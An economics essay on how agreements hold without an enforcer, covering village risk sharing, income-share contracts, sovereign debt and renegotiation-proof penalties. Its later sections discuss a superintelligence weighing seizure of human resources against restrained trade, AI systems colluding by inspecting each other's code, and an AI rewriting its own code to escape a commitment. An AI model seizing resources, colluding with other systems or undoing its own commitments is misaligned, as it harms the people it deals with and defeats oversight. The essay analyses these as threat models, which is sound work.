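A court lets people promise goods that they do not have yet. In Koeppl's model, parties can pay for enforcement, and they choose how much punishing power to buy before they see each period's incomes. With two possible income levels, they buy more when the agreement promises one party much more than the other in the future. Koeppl notes that if one party leaves the arrangement, the other may do best to leave too, and then nobody pays for the punishment.

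Young baseball players have used enforceable contracts to insure themselves against failure. Big League Advance, which the former pitcher Michael Schwimer founded in 2016, gives them money in return for a share of their future earnings. A player who never reaches the major leagues owes nothing, so the firm relies on the few who become stars to cover its losses on the rest. According to SanDiegoVille (2025), the firm has signed more than 700 athletes.

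Fernando Tatis Jr. was 18 and living in the Dominican Republic when he signed a contract with a firm in 2017, according to Courthouse News' *Tatís strikes out in fight against contract signed as a teen*. He took $2 million in return for 10 per cent of his baseball earnings for 25 years if he reached the major leagues. Leaving aside interest, he would lose money on the deal only if he earned more than $20 million. Sports Illustrated's *Fernando Tatis Jr. Ruling Could Have Major Implications* reports that he told The Athletic in 2018 that if he made big money, "I'm not going to care about giving that money away". In 2021 he signed a 14-year, $340 million contract with the San Diego Padres, of which the firm's share is $34 million. He stopped paying in 2024.

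The firm took him to arbitration, a private hearing whose result both sides agree in advance to accept. In June 2025, before the arbitrator decided, Tatis sued to void the contract, arguing that it was an illegal loan from an unlicensed lender and that the firm had misled him. Bell (2025), in *San Diego Padres Right Fielder Loses Breach of Contract Arbitration*, reports that the arbitrator ruled against Tatis on 11 September 2025 and ordered him to pay about $3.74 million. Of that, $3.23 million was overdue payments and the rest was interest, lawyers' fees and costs.

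Tatis then asked a San Diego court to set the award aside, and Judge Judy Bae refused on 22 May 2026. She held that he should have challenged the contract's legality before the arbitration began. According to Front Office Sports' *Padres Star Fernando Tatis on Hook for Millions After Legal Setback* (2026), she agreed with him that California law applied, and his lawyer says she did not rule on the merits of the contract. Times of San Diego's *Fernando Tatis struggles* (2026) reports that his legal team planned to appeal.

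The contract had therefore held until then, though it took the firm 20 months to get from the start of arbitration to the judge's ruling. Players other than Tatis have also resisted. The catcher Francisco Mejía sued in 2018 over a deal that gave him $360,000 for 10 per cent of his pay, but later dropped the case. In June 2025 the firm sued the outfielder Franmil Reyes for about $405,000 in missed payments, plus interest, according to AP's *Padres star Tatis sues Big League Advance in attempt to get out*.

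Powell compares agreements between states to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a lawsuit. He notes that arbitration does little good if the loser can go to court anyway or ignore the result. Tatis did go to court, but the rule against late challenges kept the arbitrator's decision in force.

His success explains why he wants to be free of the contract, but it doesn't show that his complaint is unfounded. A player who never reaches the major leagues owes nothing and has no reason to ask whether the firm needed a licence, so even sound complaints will come only from players who succeed. A fairer test is whether the complaint would have been just as good on the day he signed. His complaint passes if the firm did hide important terms or lend illegally. Regret that 10 per cent turned out to be $34 million would not pass, since both sides knew in 2017 that he might become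 rich.

### Giving power away

Sometimes no court can enforce an agreement between the parties. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in 2000 that elites in this position, such as those in nineteenth-century Britain, bound themselves by extending the right to vote. In their model, poor people can threaten a revolution only at certain times. When they do, the rich can offer to tax themselves and share the money, but once the unrest passes, the rich will have no reason to go on paying. The poor can foresee this, so the offer may not prevent a revolution. Giving them the vote can prevent one, because they will still have a say over taxes after the unrest is over.

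The rich in this model, like the rising state in the war example, are weak now but expect to become strong again. Powell counts the model among those that share the logic of preventive war. The rich know which side they are on, and they give up power because a promise to use it gently would not satisfy the poor.

The rich can still try to take the vote back, but this is harder than stopping a payment because they would have to organise a coup, which takes resources and may fail. Acemoglu and Robinson's later work considers when the rich will attempt one anyway. The danger of a coup is greater in very unequal societies, where democratic taxes cost the rich more. Like pledges of income, this device is weakest where the parties' positions are furthest apart.

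### Promises to share the profits of AI

A company that builds advanced AI might one day earn far more than any company has before. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed that such companies sign a "Windfall Clause", committing them to give away a substantial part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity. The clause measured profits against world economic output, so that a company would owe nothing until its profits were unprecedented. They thought companies might sign because the expected cost was low and the promise would earn goodwill from employees, governments and the public.

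Suppose a company thinks it has one chance in a thousand of earning $5 trillion in a year, and promises to give away half if it does. When it signs, the promise has an expected cost of $2.5 billion. If the profits arrive, keeping the promise costs $2.5 trillion. The low odds make the promise easy to sign, but the temptation to break it later is a thousand times larger than the cost the company considered when signing. A company this rich could also spend heavily on lawyers and lobbying, or move its profits somewhere the clause doesn't reach. It can't lock away money it doesn't have yet, but it could give away shares, so that the holder would own part of the profits from the start.

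OpenAI had already made a related promise. In 2019 the nonprofit that founded it set up a company to raise money from investors and capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any value beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would replace the caps with ordinary shares. It said the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate the field, but not now that there were many strong competitors. It also needed money, and investors had made part of a large funding round conditional on a new structure. The change took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises far enough.

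Whether the nonprofit lost by this depends on how valuable the company becomes. Suppose the capped returns would have totaled *T*, and the nonprofit would have received nothing until the company had paid them all. If the company is worth *V*, the nonprofit would have had *V* − *T* under the caps and now has 0.26*V*, leaving aside its right to further shares. The caps would have given it more if *V* exceeded about 1.35*T*. On these assumptions, the nonprofit gains if OpenAI does moderately well and loses if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that the caps were meant to share.

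The organisations that had made OpenAI's capped-profit arrangement changed it by agreement, unlike a farmer who reneges by refusing to hand over grain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, did not block the change. But the people meant to benefit from profits above the caps had no vote. A commitment of this kind depends on who has the power to waive it. Here the nonprofit represented those people and was the only body with a claim to the excess profits, but it also controlled the company that wanted the investors' money, so it had its own reasons to give up the claim.

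### Who binds whom?

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the political theorist Jon Elster compared self-binding to Ulysses telling his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He treated constitutions as a similar way for a society to bind itself. He largely gave up this view in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), where he argued that the people who write constitutions mostly want to bind others, such as their political opponents or later generations. He cited the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that people in politics never try to bind themselves, only others, and thought it exaggerated but close to the truth.

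Elster added that Ulysses could rely on his crew not to untie him, but there is nobody outside a society to hold it to its constitution. An AI that wrote a commitment into its own code would have a similar problem if nobody else could stop it from rewriting that code.

The objection applies to some of these devices more than others. The rich who extended the vote bound their grandchildren along with themselves. Tatis is closer to Ulysses because he both signed the contract and had to pay, although in 2018 he talked about the money he would have if he became rich as if it would belong to somebody else.

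Real uncertainty about roles answers part of Elster's objection, because parties with equal odds of being strong cannot write a rule that binds only the other side. This answer is weaker when the parties can guess their roles. In the 1.5/0.5 example, a party that thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being strong gains 0.473 in utility from an equal split, more than three times what it would gain at even odds. It has a very good reason to propose a binding rule, which will most likely bind its partner. The partner, with an 80 per cent chance of being strong, would refuse the rule if it could. If the first party has enough votes or soldiers to impose the rule, it may still be a good rule, but the partner never had a reason to want it and will look for a way out from the start.

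## When does the prospect of future dealings hold the strong party?

The farmer with the good harvest has no reason to feed his neighbour if he cares only about this winter. But he will farm again next year, and he may have the bad harvest then. Kocherlakota (1993), in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, argues that people who care nothing for each other may still share for this reason. Those who are rich now will be poor again at some point, so they give now in order to receive then.

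### The condition for staying

Suppose the two parties in the 1.5/0.5 example deal with each other every year, and each year they are equally likely to be the strong one, regardless of what happened before. They can't store goods. If either ever refuses to pay, they stop sharing permanently. This assumes they would carry out that threat, which they might not.

A strong party that refuses gains 0.405 in utility this year, as it would in a single round. From next year on it loses the benefit of sharing, which is worth 0.144 a year. Let δ be its discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year relative to this one. A yearly benefit that starts next year is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + … times one year's benefit, and that sum is δ/(1 − δ). So the strong party stays if

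0.405 ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × 0.144.

In general, the strong party stays if its gain from leaving today does not exceed the discounted value of future sharing. Solving for the discount factor δ gives 0.405/(0.405 + 0.144), so the equal split enforces itself if δ is at least 0.738. *Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing* (Laczó 2008) derives this formula for two identical parties. This threshold does not require much patience, since a party exactly at it would give up a unit of utility this year only for at least 1.35 units next year.

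The condition is easier to meet when the gap between the two incomes is wider. With incomes of 1.9 and 0.1 the threshold falls to 0.436, and with 1.1 and 0.9 it rises to 0.95. A wider gap makes refusing more tempting, but it increases the harm of going without insurance even more. Pledges of income, by contrast, secure less of the gain as the gap widens. Laczó also shows that the threshold falls when the parties dislike risk more. If they valued goods at −1/*c* instead of ln *c*, a δ of 0.5 would be enough.

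All this assumes that the strong party may be weak next year. If it has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its role each year, the threshold for δ rises from 0.738 to 0.934, and at 99 per cent it rises to 0.993. A party that is sure to stay strong would never benefit from the insurance the agreement provides, so no δ below 1 makes it stay.

The discount factor also has to account for the chance that the arrangement ends for some other reason. A party that weights next year's utility at 0.95, but sees only a 75 per cent chance that its partner will still be there, has an effective δ of 0.71 and will refuse. If both know which year will be the last, the strong party refuses in that year. The strong party in the year before therefore has nothing to lose by refusing, and the same is true of every earlier year.

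Some punishment besides the loss of future sharing can stop this unravelling. *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment* (Ligon, Thomas and Worrall, 2002) allows for a direct penalty, such as pressure from neighbours or a reprimand from the village council. In the example, a party with a δ of 0.6 would keep to the equal split if refusing also brought a penalty of 0.19 in shame. If there were only one round, the penalty would have to be 0.405.

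### Partial sharing

Parties who are too impatient for the equal split can still agree on a smaller transfer. The table shows the largest transfer the strong party in the example will make, and how much of the ex ante gain from full sharing it secures.

| δ | Strong party hands over | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 98% |
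| 0.738 or more | 0.50 | 100% |

In a single round, the strong party would not give up even a tenth of a unit. When the parties expect to deal again, a small transfer can work because the first bit of goods transferred matters three times as much to the weak party, which has 0.5 units, as to the strong party, which has 1.5.

In a 1993 model of such arrangements by the economists Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion, the transfer depends only on this year's incomes, so a party that gave generously last year has no special claim this year. The parties can do better if transfers also depend on past ones. Suppose there are also years in which both have 1 unit, that each of the three cases is equally likely, and that δ is 0.7. If only current incomes count, the strong party will hand over at most about 0.225 units. If past transfers count too, it will hand over about 0.306, because the other party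 gives it 0.135 in each later year of equal incomes until the other party has been strong itself. On average the parties then get 83 per cent of the gain from full sharing, instead of 73 per cent.

Ligon and colleagues prove that the best self-enforcing agreements all follow one rule. For every combination of incomes, both parties would accept a certain range of divisions rather than leave. If last year's division lies within this year's range, the parties keep it. Otherwise, they move it only to the nearest edge of the range, where the party that was tempted to leave is just willing to stay. The terms then remain in that party's favour until the other party is tempted to leave.

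Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall had found the same pattern in 1988 in a model of wages. A worker who dislikes risk can quit at any time for the going wage, and the employer can replace him at that wage. The best contract keeps his pay steady as the going wage moves. It changes his pay only when one side would otherwise walk away, and only by enough to prevent that.

With memory, a gift looks rather like a loan. Ligon and colleagues call this mixture of gift and loan "quasi-credit", and they report that much lending in poor villages works this way. The parties usually write nothing down, the borrower puts up no collateral, and the lender may delay or forgive the debt if the borrower has more bad luck. Repayment creates a second temptation to renege, since the party that owes the 0.135 could refuse to pay it. In the example, that party is only just willing to pay, which is why the repayment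 isn't larger.

### What happens in the long run

The terms move whenever a party is tempted to renege. Kocherlakota proved that where they end up depends on whether any form of full risk sharing is self-enforcing.

If it can, every efficient agreement eventually settles into full sharing, and the lack of an enforcer stops mattering. In the example with a δ of 0.9, the parties can sustain any fixed division that gives each of them at least 0.915 of the 2 units every year. Suppose one party bargained badly and starts with only 0.87. The first time it is strong, it would leave rather than accept that share, so its share rises to 0.915 and stays there.

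If no full-sharing arrangement is self-enforcing, the terms never settle, and each party's consumption keeps rising and falling with its own income. In the long run, a party's prospects are the same whether its initial bargain was good or bad. According to the abstract of the published version of *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota, 1996), incomplete sharing in the long run is always inefficient among patient enough parties and always efficient among less patient ones.

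The problem is much milder if only one side can leave. Suppose δ is 0.6 and one party has bound itself to the agreement. The free party will stay if it gets 1.08 units every year, whatever its income. The bound party then gets a steady 0.92, which is better than going without sharing, worth a steady 0.866 to it. Both are fully protected against bad years, which neither would be if both were free to leave. A party can therefore gain by binding itself even when its partner does not.

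### Evidence from Indian villages

In 1994 the economist Robert Townsend tested whether households in Indian villages insure each other fully. If they do, a household's consumption should follow the village's total consumption, and its own income should make no further difference. Households came fairly close to this, but their own income still mattered. Studies of villages in Ghana, northern Nigeria, Pakistan, the Philippines and elsewhere also rejected full insurance.

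Ligon and colleagues asked whether the temptation to leave could explain the shortfall. Using Townsend's data from three villages, they treated each household as one party and the rest of its village as the other. They estimated how each household's income varied, took its first-year consumption as the starting terms, and used their rule to predict its consumption in every later year from actual incomes. They did this for many combinations of patience, dislike of risk and direct penalty, and kept the one that fitted best.

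They compared these predictions with those of full insurance and of a model without memory, fitted in a similar way. In all three villages, the predictions of the model with memory correlated best with actual consumption, and both models in which households could leave did better than full insurance. Because they chose the values to fit the data, the comparison between models is better evidence than the fit itself. They say the model with memory fully explains how consumption responds to changes in income, which was Townsend's puzzle.

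The model does worse at predicting each household's average consumption. Wealthier households tend to consume less than it predicts, so the strong in these villages seem to take less than their power to leave would get them. Altruism is one possible reason. Ligon and colleagues cite Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig's study of India and Pakistan, which found that the temptation to leave substantially limits transfers and that altruism relaxes the limit. But they also cite work that found little sign that altruism motivates Philippine rice farmers, who share within networks of friends and family.

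### Reputation with third parties

A strong party that no longer needs the weak one may still need other people. Suppose it owes one last payment of half a unit to a partner it will never deal with again, and from next year it could enter a yearly sharing arrangement with somebody new, with even odds of being strong. If the new people learn that it did not pay, they will refuse, and it will live on its own income. Let *p* be the chance that they learn. The party pays if

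0.405 ≤ *p* × δ/(1 − δ) × 0.144.

When δ is 0.9, the strong party pays only if *p*, the probability that they will learn, is at least 0.31. When δ is 0.8, *p* has to be at least 0.70, and when δ is 0.738, the party pays only if it is certain that they will learn.

For *p* to be high, other people must know both that the party did not pay and that it was strong, because a party with a ruined harvest owes nothing. Kocherlakota thinks it unlikely that anyone could hide prosperity in a small village, but a company or a state can often dispute how well it is doing. Future partners must also remember the breach and recognize the party that committed it. Someone who can move to another town or trade under a new name escapes most of the penalty.

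The economic historian Avner Greif described a group that met these conditions. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants in the eleventh-century Mediterranean, relied on agents in distant ports who could easily have kept the goods. The traders wrote to each other constantly about their agents' conduct and expected one another not to hire an agent who had cheated any of them. An agent tempted to steal from one merchant therefore had to weigh the gain against his future work for all of them.

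Neither reputation nor Hobbes's answer to the Foole gives a party that expects to stay strong a reason to keep its agreements. Reputation can also fail to bind a party that may become weak, if that party can buy protection elsewhere. Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff showed this in 1989 for countries that borrow abroad. Instead of repaying its lenders, a country can put the money it owes into an account that pays out in bad years. Because the country pays in advance, whoever runs the account need not trust it. Ligon and colleagues note that access to such an account, with a suitable return, would undo any sharing agreement without direct penalties. They leave these accounts out because they think them unrealistic for most villages, but a rich state or company can often buy something close.

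### Restraint without any risk of becoming weak

So far the strong party has kept the agreement because it may need help. It may also hold back because it wants what the weak party will produce. Thompson's *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025) argues that this applies to a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only resources. His example is a system that makes paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

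He starts with a system weak enough for governments to punish, which will trade for the zinc as long as punishment is credible. He then supposes that it is too strong to punish but has rivals of equal strength. If it takes everything, people move their production to a rival that takes less. It can take *S* once and then a small amount *s* each year after people have left, or it can take a moderate amount *T* every year. It prefers moderation if

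δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If a superintelligence could either seize 100 units at once and 5 a year afterwards, or take 40 every year, it would choose the 40 as long as its discount factor, δ, were at least 0.63. The same condition holds if it has no rivals and people cannot flee, because people who have lost everything produce less. Here Thompson follows the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has a stake in its prosperity. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He adds that it might even limit its own power to take, so that people would produce more.

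In the hardest case, the system has only one chance to take anything. Thompson points out that even then it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. If people produce only enough to live on, robbing them isn't worth the trouble. A system that wants more has to trade on credit, paying in advance and waiting for delivery. It will do this if the discounted value of the delivery is greater than what it would get by leaving people alone. The model comes from Peter Leeson's study of bandits and the people who traded with them in precolonial west central Africa. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people have no credible way to punish the system and nowhere to flee, and that the system be short-sighted.

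Unlike the farmers' agreement, this kind of restraint can last when one party is permanently strong, but it guarantees the weak party much less. People get whatever share makes them most useful to the system, and Thompson accepts that a patient slave-owner would also fit his model. That also weakens the case for credit, since a system able to force people to mine zinc would not have to pay them first. The game in his model ends on delivery, so it does not explain why the system could not take back its payment once it had the zinc.

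The argument also depends on human output being worth more to the system than anything else it could do with the same land and energy. Thompson appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to leave a task to someone who is worse at it if one's own time is better spent elsewhere. That gives people work to do, but their work may still be worth less than the food and space they need. If the system could replace them with machines, its income after seizing everything would be higher than *T*, and patience would then count in favour of seizing. Thompson suggests that if a system needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, they might bribe it to stop, but it is hard to see what they could offer if it wants nothing they have.

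### When the strong leave together

The condition for staying assumes that a party that leaves must live alone. That is true when there are only two parties, but a village has many strong households in any year, and they can leave together.

Suppose each household in a very large village gets 1.5 or 0.5 units each year with even odds, independently of the others. Everyone shares equally, so each household ends up with a steady 1 unit. Ten strong households that leave together keep 1.5 each this year and then share among themselves. This averages out most of their luck, so they lose only about 9 per cent of the yearly benefit of sharing. If they can trust each other afterwards, the village can hold them only if δ is at least 0.97, compared with 0.738 for a household that has to leave alone.

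Garance Genicot and Debraj Ray concluded in 2003 that an agreement has to withstand the departure of any group that could itself hold together, which limits how large a sharing group can be. In their model, people who leave can share only with others from the same group. Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Coalition-Proof Risk Sharing Under Frictions*, let people who leave also recruit outsiders, so the new group can be as large as the old one and insure its members just as well.

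The strong want only other strong people as founding members. Members of a new group start on equal terms and share its income equally in the first year, so a weak founder would lower the others' shares. After that, chance again decides who is strong and who is weak, and the new group is no different from the old one except that its members have avoided one payment to the weak. If strength tends to last, the founders gain even more, because most of them will still be strong the next year.

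What can hold them back is the risk that the new group fails to form. Cole and colleagues call the chance that it succeeds π, and they assume that people whose group fails live on their own incomes from then on. Full sharing then survives only if

π ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)/δ × 0.405/0.144,

with the figures from the example filled in. With a δ of 0.9, the chance of success must be no more than about 69 per cent. With 0.8 it must be below 30 per cent. This is the condition for reputation seen from the other side, since in both cases the strong party stays only because it may end up alone.

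In *Social Capital*, Cole, Krueger and colleagues (2021) describe π as a society's social capital, meaning its members' ability to reach a shared belief that they will cooperate. The ability that lets people form a sharing group also lets the rich form a second one without the poor. In their model, groups are therefore more likely to form where π is higher, but when full sharing cannot be achieved, the groups that form share less.

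Even if a new group were certain to succeed, some sharing could survive, provided that joining a group costs something. In one example from Cole and colleagues, every strong member pays in a small amount, and each weak member who was strong the year before receives twice that amount. Nobody qualifies in the first year, so the group destroys the first payments. A strong member who leaves saves one payment but is not covered if he is weak the next year. With the example's incomes, he stays if δ is above a third. If new groups instead gave the first payments to their weak members, who had paid nothing in, leaving would be more attractive.

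The weakness of this device is that the founders of a new group would rather not destroy anything. Cole and colleagues assume that the founders copy the old group's rules, including the waste. If the founders can instead choose any rules that would hold, then for high values of π no agreement is safe from departures.

There is some evidence that joint departures matter. Tessa Bold observes in *Implications of Endogenous Group Formation for Efficient Risk-Sharing* that people in poor countries mostly share risk within small groups such as extended families. Standard models, in which people can only leave alone, predict sharing across the whole village, and more of it than economists find. Cole and colleagues report that Bold and Tobias Broer later estimated a model with joint departures on Indian village data. The stable groups were typically small, and the predicted consumption was closer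 to the data than in the standard model.

Joint departure is also a problem for Thompson's hope that people could flee from one superintelligence to another. He mentions collusion between the systems as one way people could lose their exit. Systems able to inspect each other's code might find it unusually easy to trust one another, and so have a high π. Such inspection would also let them keep agreements with people, if people had anything to offer them, but it would make an agreement that leaves people out just as easy to keep.

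## Do the penalties survive renegotiation?

The calculations in the last section assumed that the parties would carry out their threat to stop sharing permanently. But carrying it out would also hurt the injured party. Suppose that in the 1.5/0.5 example δ is 0.738, just high enough for the equal split to be self-enforcing. Never sharing again is worth −0.549 to each party from the next year on, and going back to the equal split is worth 0. The strong farmer can therefore keep his grain this winter and propose in spring that they return to the equal split, and his neighbour gains by agreeing. If the strong farmer expects this, the threat does not deter him.

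Ray (2006), in the lecture notes *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, gives a two-round example. In each round, two players can coordinate on an outcome that gives each of them 4, 3 or 1. A player who departs alone from the outcome that gives 4 gets 5, while nobody gains by departing alone from the other two. The players might plan to take 4 each in the first round, followed by 3 each if both complied and 1 each if somebody cheated. A cheat then gains 1 and later loses 2, so the plan works if the discount factor δ is at least one half. But if the players can talk again before the second round, they will choose 3 over 1 whatever happened in the first. Cheating then brings no later loss, so they can't sustain 4 each in the first round, and both end up worse off than if they couldn't renegotiate.

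### Penalties that the parties would not cancel

In game theory, an equilibrium of a repeated game is a plan for what each party will do after every possible history. It is subgame-perfect if neither party could ever gain by departing from it alone. The threat never to share again passes this test, because neither party gains by giving grain to someone who will never give any back. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, added a test for departures the parties might make together. Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, independently arrived at the same idea.

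A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if it has no two continuations such that both parties are strictly better off under one than under the other. A continuation is what the equilibrium plan prescribes from some point on, given what has happened so far. So the parties must never reach a point where they would both rather switch to another part of their plan. The threat to permanently stop sharing fails this test, because after a breach both parties prefer the continuation worth 0 to the one worth −0.549.

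This test is easy to pass. An equilibrium in which the parties never share passes it, since their plan is the same after every history. Farrell and Maskin therefore define a stricter test. A weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium is strongly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is strictly worse for both parties than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. Some games, including one in which two very patient firms compete on price, have no equilibrium that passes the stricter test.

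Both tests assume that a new agreement replaces the old one. Farrell and Maskin describe an alternative by Geir Asheim, in which either party can insist on going back to the original plan. Someone who agrees to cancel a penalty then risks that the partner will cheat and escape punishment by invoking the old plan. This can make cancelling unwise even when both would gain from it.

### A penalty that the injured party wants to keep

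The parties in the example can replace their threat with a temporary, one-sided penalty. A party that refuses to pay gets no help when it is weak until it has been strong once and handed over its half unit. During the penalty, the other party keeps all 1.5 units whenever it is strong. Equal sharing resumes afterward.

Let *V* be what the penalty is worth to the breaker at the start of a year, before the incomes are known. Half the time the breaker is strong, pays, and gets 0 this year and in every later year. The other half it is weak, gets ln 0.5, and the penalty continues. So

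*V* = ½ × 0 + ½(ln 0.5 + δ*V*), which gives *V* = ½ ln 0.5 / (1 − δ/2).

By the same reasoning, the injured party's value is ½ ln 1.5 / (1 − δ/2). When δ is 0.738, the possible responses to a breach are worth the following from the next year on.

| Response to a breach | Breaker | Injured party |
|---|---|---|
| Forgive and resume sharing | 0 | 0 |
| No help until the breaker has paid once | −0.549 | 0.321 |
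| Stop sharing permanently | −0.549 | −0.549 |

The temporary penalty is as bad for the breaker as never sharing again, though it lasts only two years on average. The breaker would like to be forgiven, but the injured party prefers the penalty, so the two won't agree to cancel it.

A strong party that refuses to pay gets 0.405 this year and *V* from next year on, so it pays if 0.405 + δ*V* is at most 0. This is true when δ is at least 0.738, the same threshold as under the harsher threat. The breaker faces the same choice when it becomes strong during the penalty, so it pays then too.

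Farrell and Maskin give a general condition for when very patient parties can find such penalties. For each party, there must be a way to play a single round that gives the other party at least what the agreement does and leaves the offender with less than the agreement does, even if the offender responds in its own best interest. In the example, the offender pays when it is strong, while its partner refuses. The partner expects 0.203 instead of 0, and the offender could get at most −0.144 by refusing as well. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games”*, found a mistake in the proof and corrected it with slightly more demanding conditions. The penalty in the example does not depend on the theorem, since it can be checked directly from the figures above.

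In most games, ruling out threats that the parties would cancel leaves them with less cooperation. The prisoner's dilemma is unusual, Farrell and Maskin explain, because one player can hold the other to the lowest payoff it can be forced to accept while doing very well itself. Price wars hurt both firms. Farrell and Maskin find that two firms fixing prices can sustain a renegotiation-proof agreement only if each gets at least nearly a third of the profits.

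### When the parties are more patient

The temporary penalty is less secure when δ is 0.9. It is then worth −0.630 to the breaker and 0.369 to the injured party. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.945 units for the breaker and 1.055 for the injured party, which is worth −0.566 to the breaker and 0.535 to the injured party, and both would keep to it. So the penalty passes the weak test but not the strong one.

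Even if the parties replace the penalty, a permanent share of 0.945 for the breaker is low enough to deter a breach. But the injured party would also accept a split that leaves the breaker with 0.96, and a breaker who expected to get that much would gain by refusing to pay.

The parties can prevent this by making the breaker pay more. With a δ of 0.9, the breaker would hand over 0.585 units the first time it is strong and keep a steady 0.915 units from then on. Before the breaker pays, this penalty is worth −1.438 to the breaker, the same as never sharing again, and 1.111 to the injured party. The penalty follows the rule that Ligon and colleagues proved for the best self-enforcing agreements, so no other agreement that both parties would keep is better for both. At a δ of 0.738, the breaker's payment falls to half a unit and the two penalties are the same.

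### Lending to governments

This harsher penalty comes from *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (Kletzer and Wright, 1998), which models loans to governments that no court can force to repay. The borrower's income fluctuates, while the lender has a steady income and does not mind risk. A party that fails to pay gets nothing more until it makes a payment large enough to give the other side the whole gain from starting again. The lender can also fail to pay, by withholding help in a bad year, and the borrower then stops paying until the lender makes up for it.

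Kletzer and Wright prove that no renegotiation of this penalty could make both sides better off, and that it is as severe as permanent exclusion, so it supports every agreement that permanent exclusion would. Their lender does not dislike risk, whereas both parties in the example do, but the result is the same. They calculate that some sharing is possible if δ is above 0.92, and full sharing if it is at least 0.96, for a borrower who strongly dislikes risk and whose income varies by about 4 per cent, as in Latin America in the 1980s.

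A borrower might try to escape the penalty by finding a new lender, but the new lender has to hand over money before the borrower can repay it. When the repayment is due, the original lender can offer to take the borrower back for a smaller payment, a strategy Kletzer and Wright call "cheat the cheater". The borrower does better by accepting and leaving the new lender unpaid. The new lender can foresee this, so it does not lend.

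This is also Kletzer and Wright's reply to Bulow and Rogoff's argument that a country can insure itself through an account instead of repaying its lenders. If nobody can make whoever holds the account pay out, the account is no safer than the original loan. Bulow and Rogoff's argument still holds if the country can use banks in places with good courts. Kletzer and Wright's model has only one borrower, so it doesn't cover a group of strong parties that leave together and share among themselves.

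Kletzer and Wright report that governments and their lenders nearly always came to new terms after a default, which fits the idea that a breach need not end the relationship. They cite Peter Lindert and Peter Morton's study of 1,552 bonds from ten governments, which found that the bonds promised on average about 2 percentage points a year more than bonds of the lenders' own governments and ended up paying 0.42 points more. These returns don't show why governments repaid. Some may have feared trade reprisals, though Kletzer and Wright cite evidence that lenders' governments were reluctant to interfere with trade.

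### When the strong party asks for new terms

The strong party can also try to renegotiate before it has broken the agreement. Once it knows its role, it can offer the weak party a tenth of a unit instead of half a unit, and say that otherwise it will pay nothing. In a single round, the weak party accepts because it would end up with 0.6 units instead of 0.5. It would refuse if the strong party were not free to ignore the old terms. Unlike Binmore's parties, who ask to go back behind the veil, this strong party keeps its role and asks only to pay less.

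If the parties will deal again, the weak party has more reason to turn down a low offer. With δ = 0.738, refusing leaves it with ln 0.5 = −0.693 this year, but the penalty that follows is worth 0.321 from next year on. After discounting the penalty, the total is −0.456, the same as having 0.634 units this year and equal shares afterwards. The weak party would therefore accept 0.134 units or more as a final settlement.

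But the settlement isn't binding. After taking the 0.134 units, the weak party can still impose the penalty next year, which is worth 0.321 to it, while going back to sharing is worth 0. A strong party that expects this is better off paying the half unit. The lack of an enforcer usually favours the strong party, but here it protects the weak one. The strong party's offer is more likely to succeed if a court would hold the weak party to a signed settlement but would not have enforced the original promise.

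The weak party can hold out more easily if it is patient. With a δ of 0.9 and Kletzer and Wright's penalty, it would reject even a final settlement for less than half a unit. A weak party that may starve this winter can't wait for next year's penalty, so it will accept whatever it can get now.

Asking for easier terms is not always an attempt to renege. Kletzer and Wright treat the repayment written into a loan as a maximum, which the parties expect to reduce when the borrower has a bad year. A government that asks for relief after a failed harvest is the weak party seeking help the arrangement was meant to provide, while one that asks during a boom is the strong party trying to pay less. In their model everyone can see the borrower's income, so a prosperous government can't pass itself off as a poor one, but real lenders often have to judge for themselves whether the borrower is poor.

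Bargaining over a debt can also favour the creditor. *Sovereign-debt Renegotiations* models such talks without the creditor's threats to punish default, on the grounds that nobody would believe them. The debtor pays because it wants better standing with lenders, and the creditor can forgive part of the debt during the talks. In every equilibrium of the model, the creditor gets the whole gain from reaching an agreement. A strong party that still wants something from the weak one may therefore gain little from reopening the terms.

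### Making renegotiation difficult

Parties can also try to rule out renegotiation in advance. Kletzer and Wright note that renegotiation is not an issue for a loan backed by collateral worth more than the repayment, provided that someone reliable will enforce the loss of the collateral. The pledges of half a unit in the 1.5/0.5 example work similarly. The holder passes the pledged goods to the weak party unless both parties tell it not to, and the weak party has no reason to do so.

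Governments have little they can credibly pledge. *Structuring and Restructuring Sovereign Debt* (2016) describes some economists' argument that government debt is deliberately made hard to restructure to compensate for this. For example, a government that owes money to thousands of bondholders can't easily get them all to accept less. But a contract that is hard to change also makes it hard to help a government that really can't pay. The paper notes that Argentina's output fell by more than 15 per cent in 2001–02, and that the disruption caused by its default, especially to its banks, was very costly. Being shut out of credit markets afterwards seems to have cost it much less.

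### A party that will never need help

All these penalties withhold future help, so at worst they leave a party with only its own income. Kocherlakota proves that a party free to refuse every transfer cannot be made worse off than that. A permanently strong party prefers its own income to the equal split, so even the worst penalty does not deter it from reneging.

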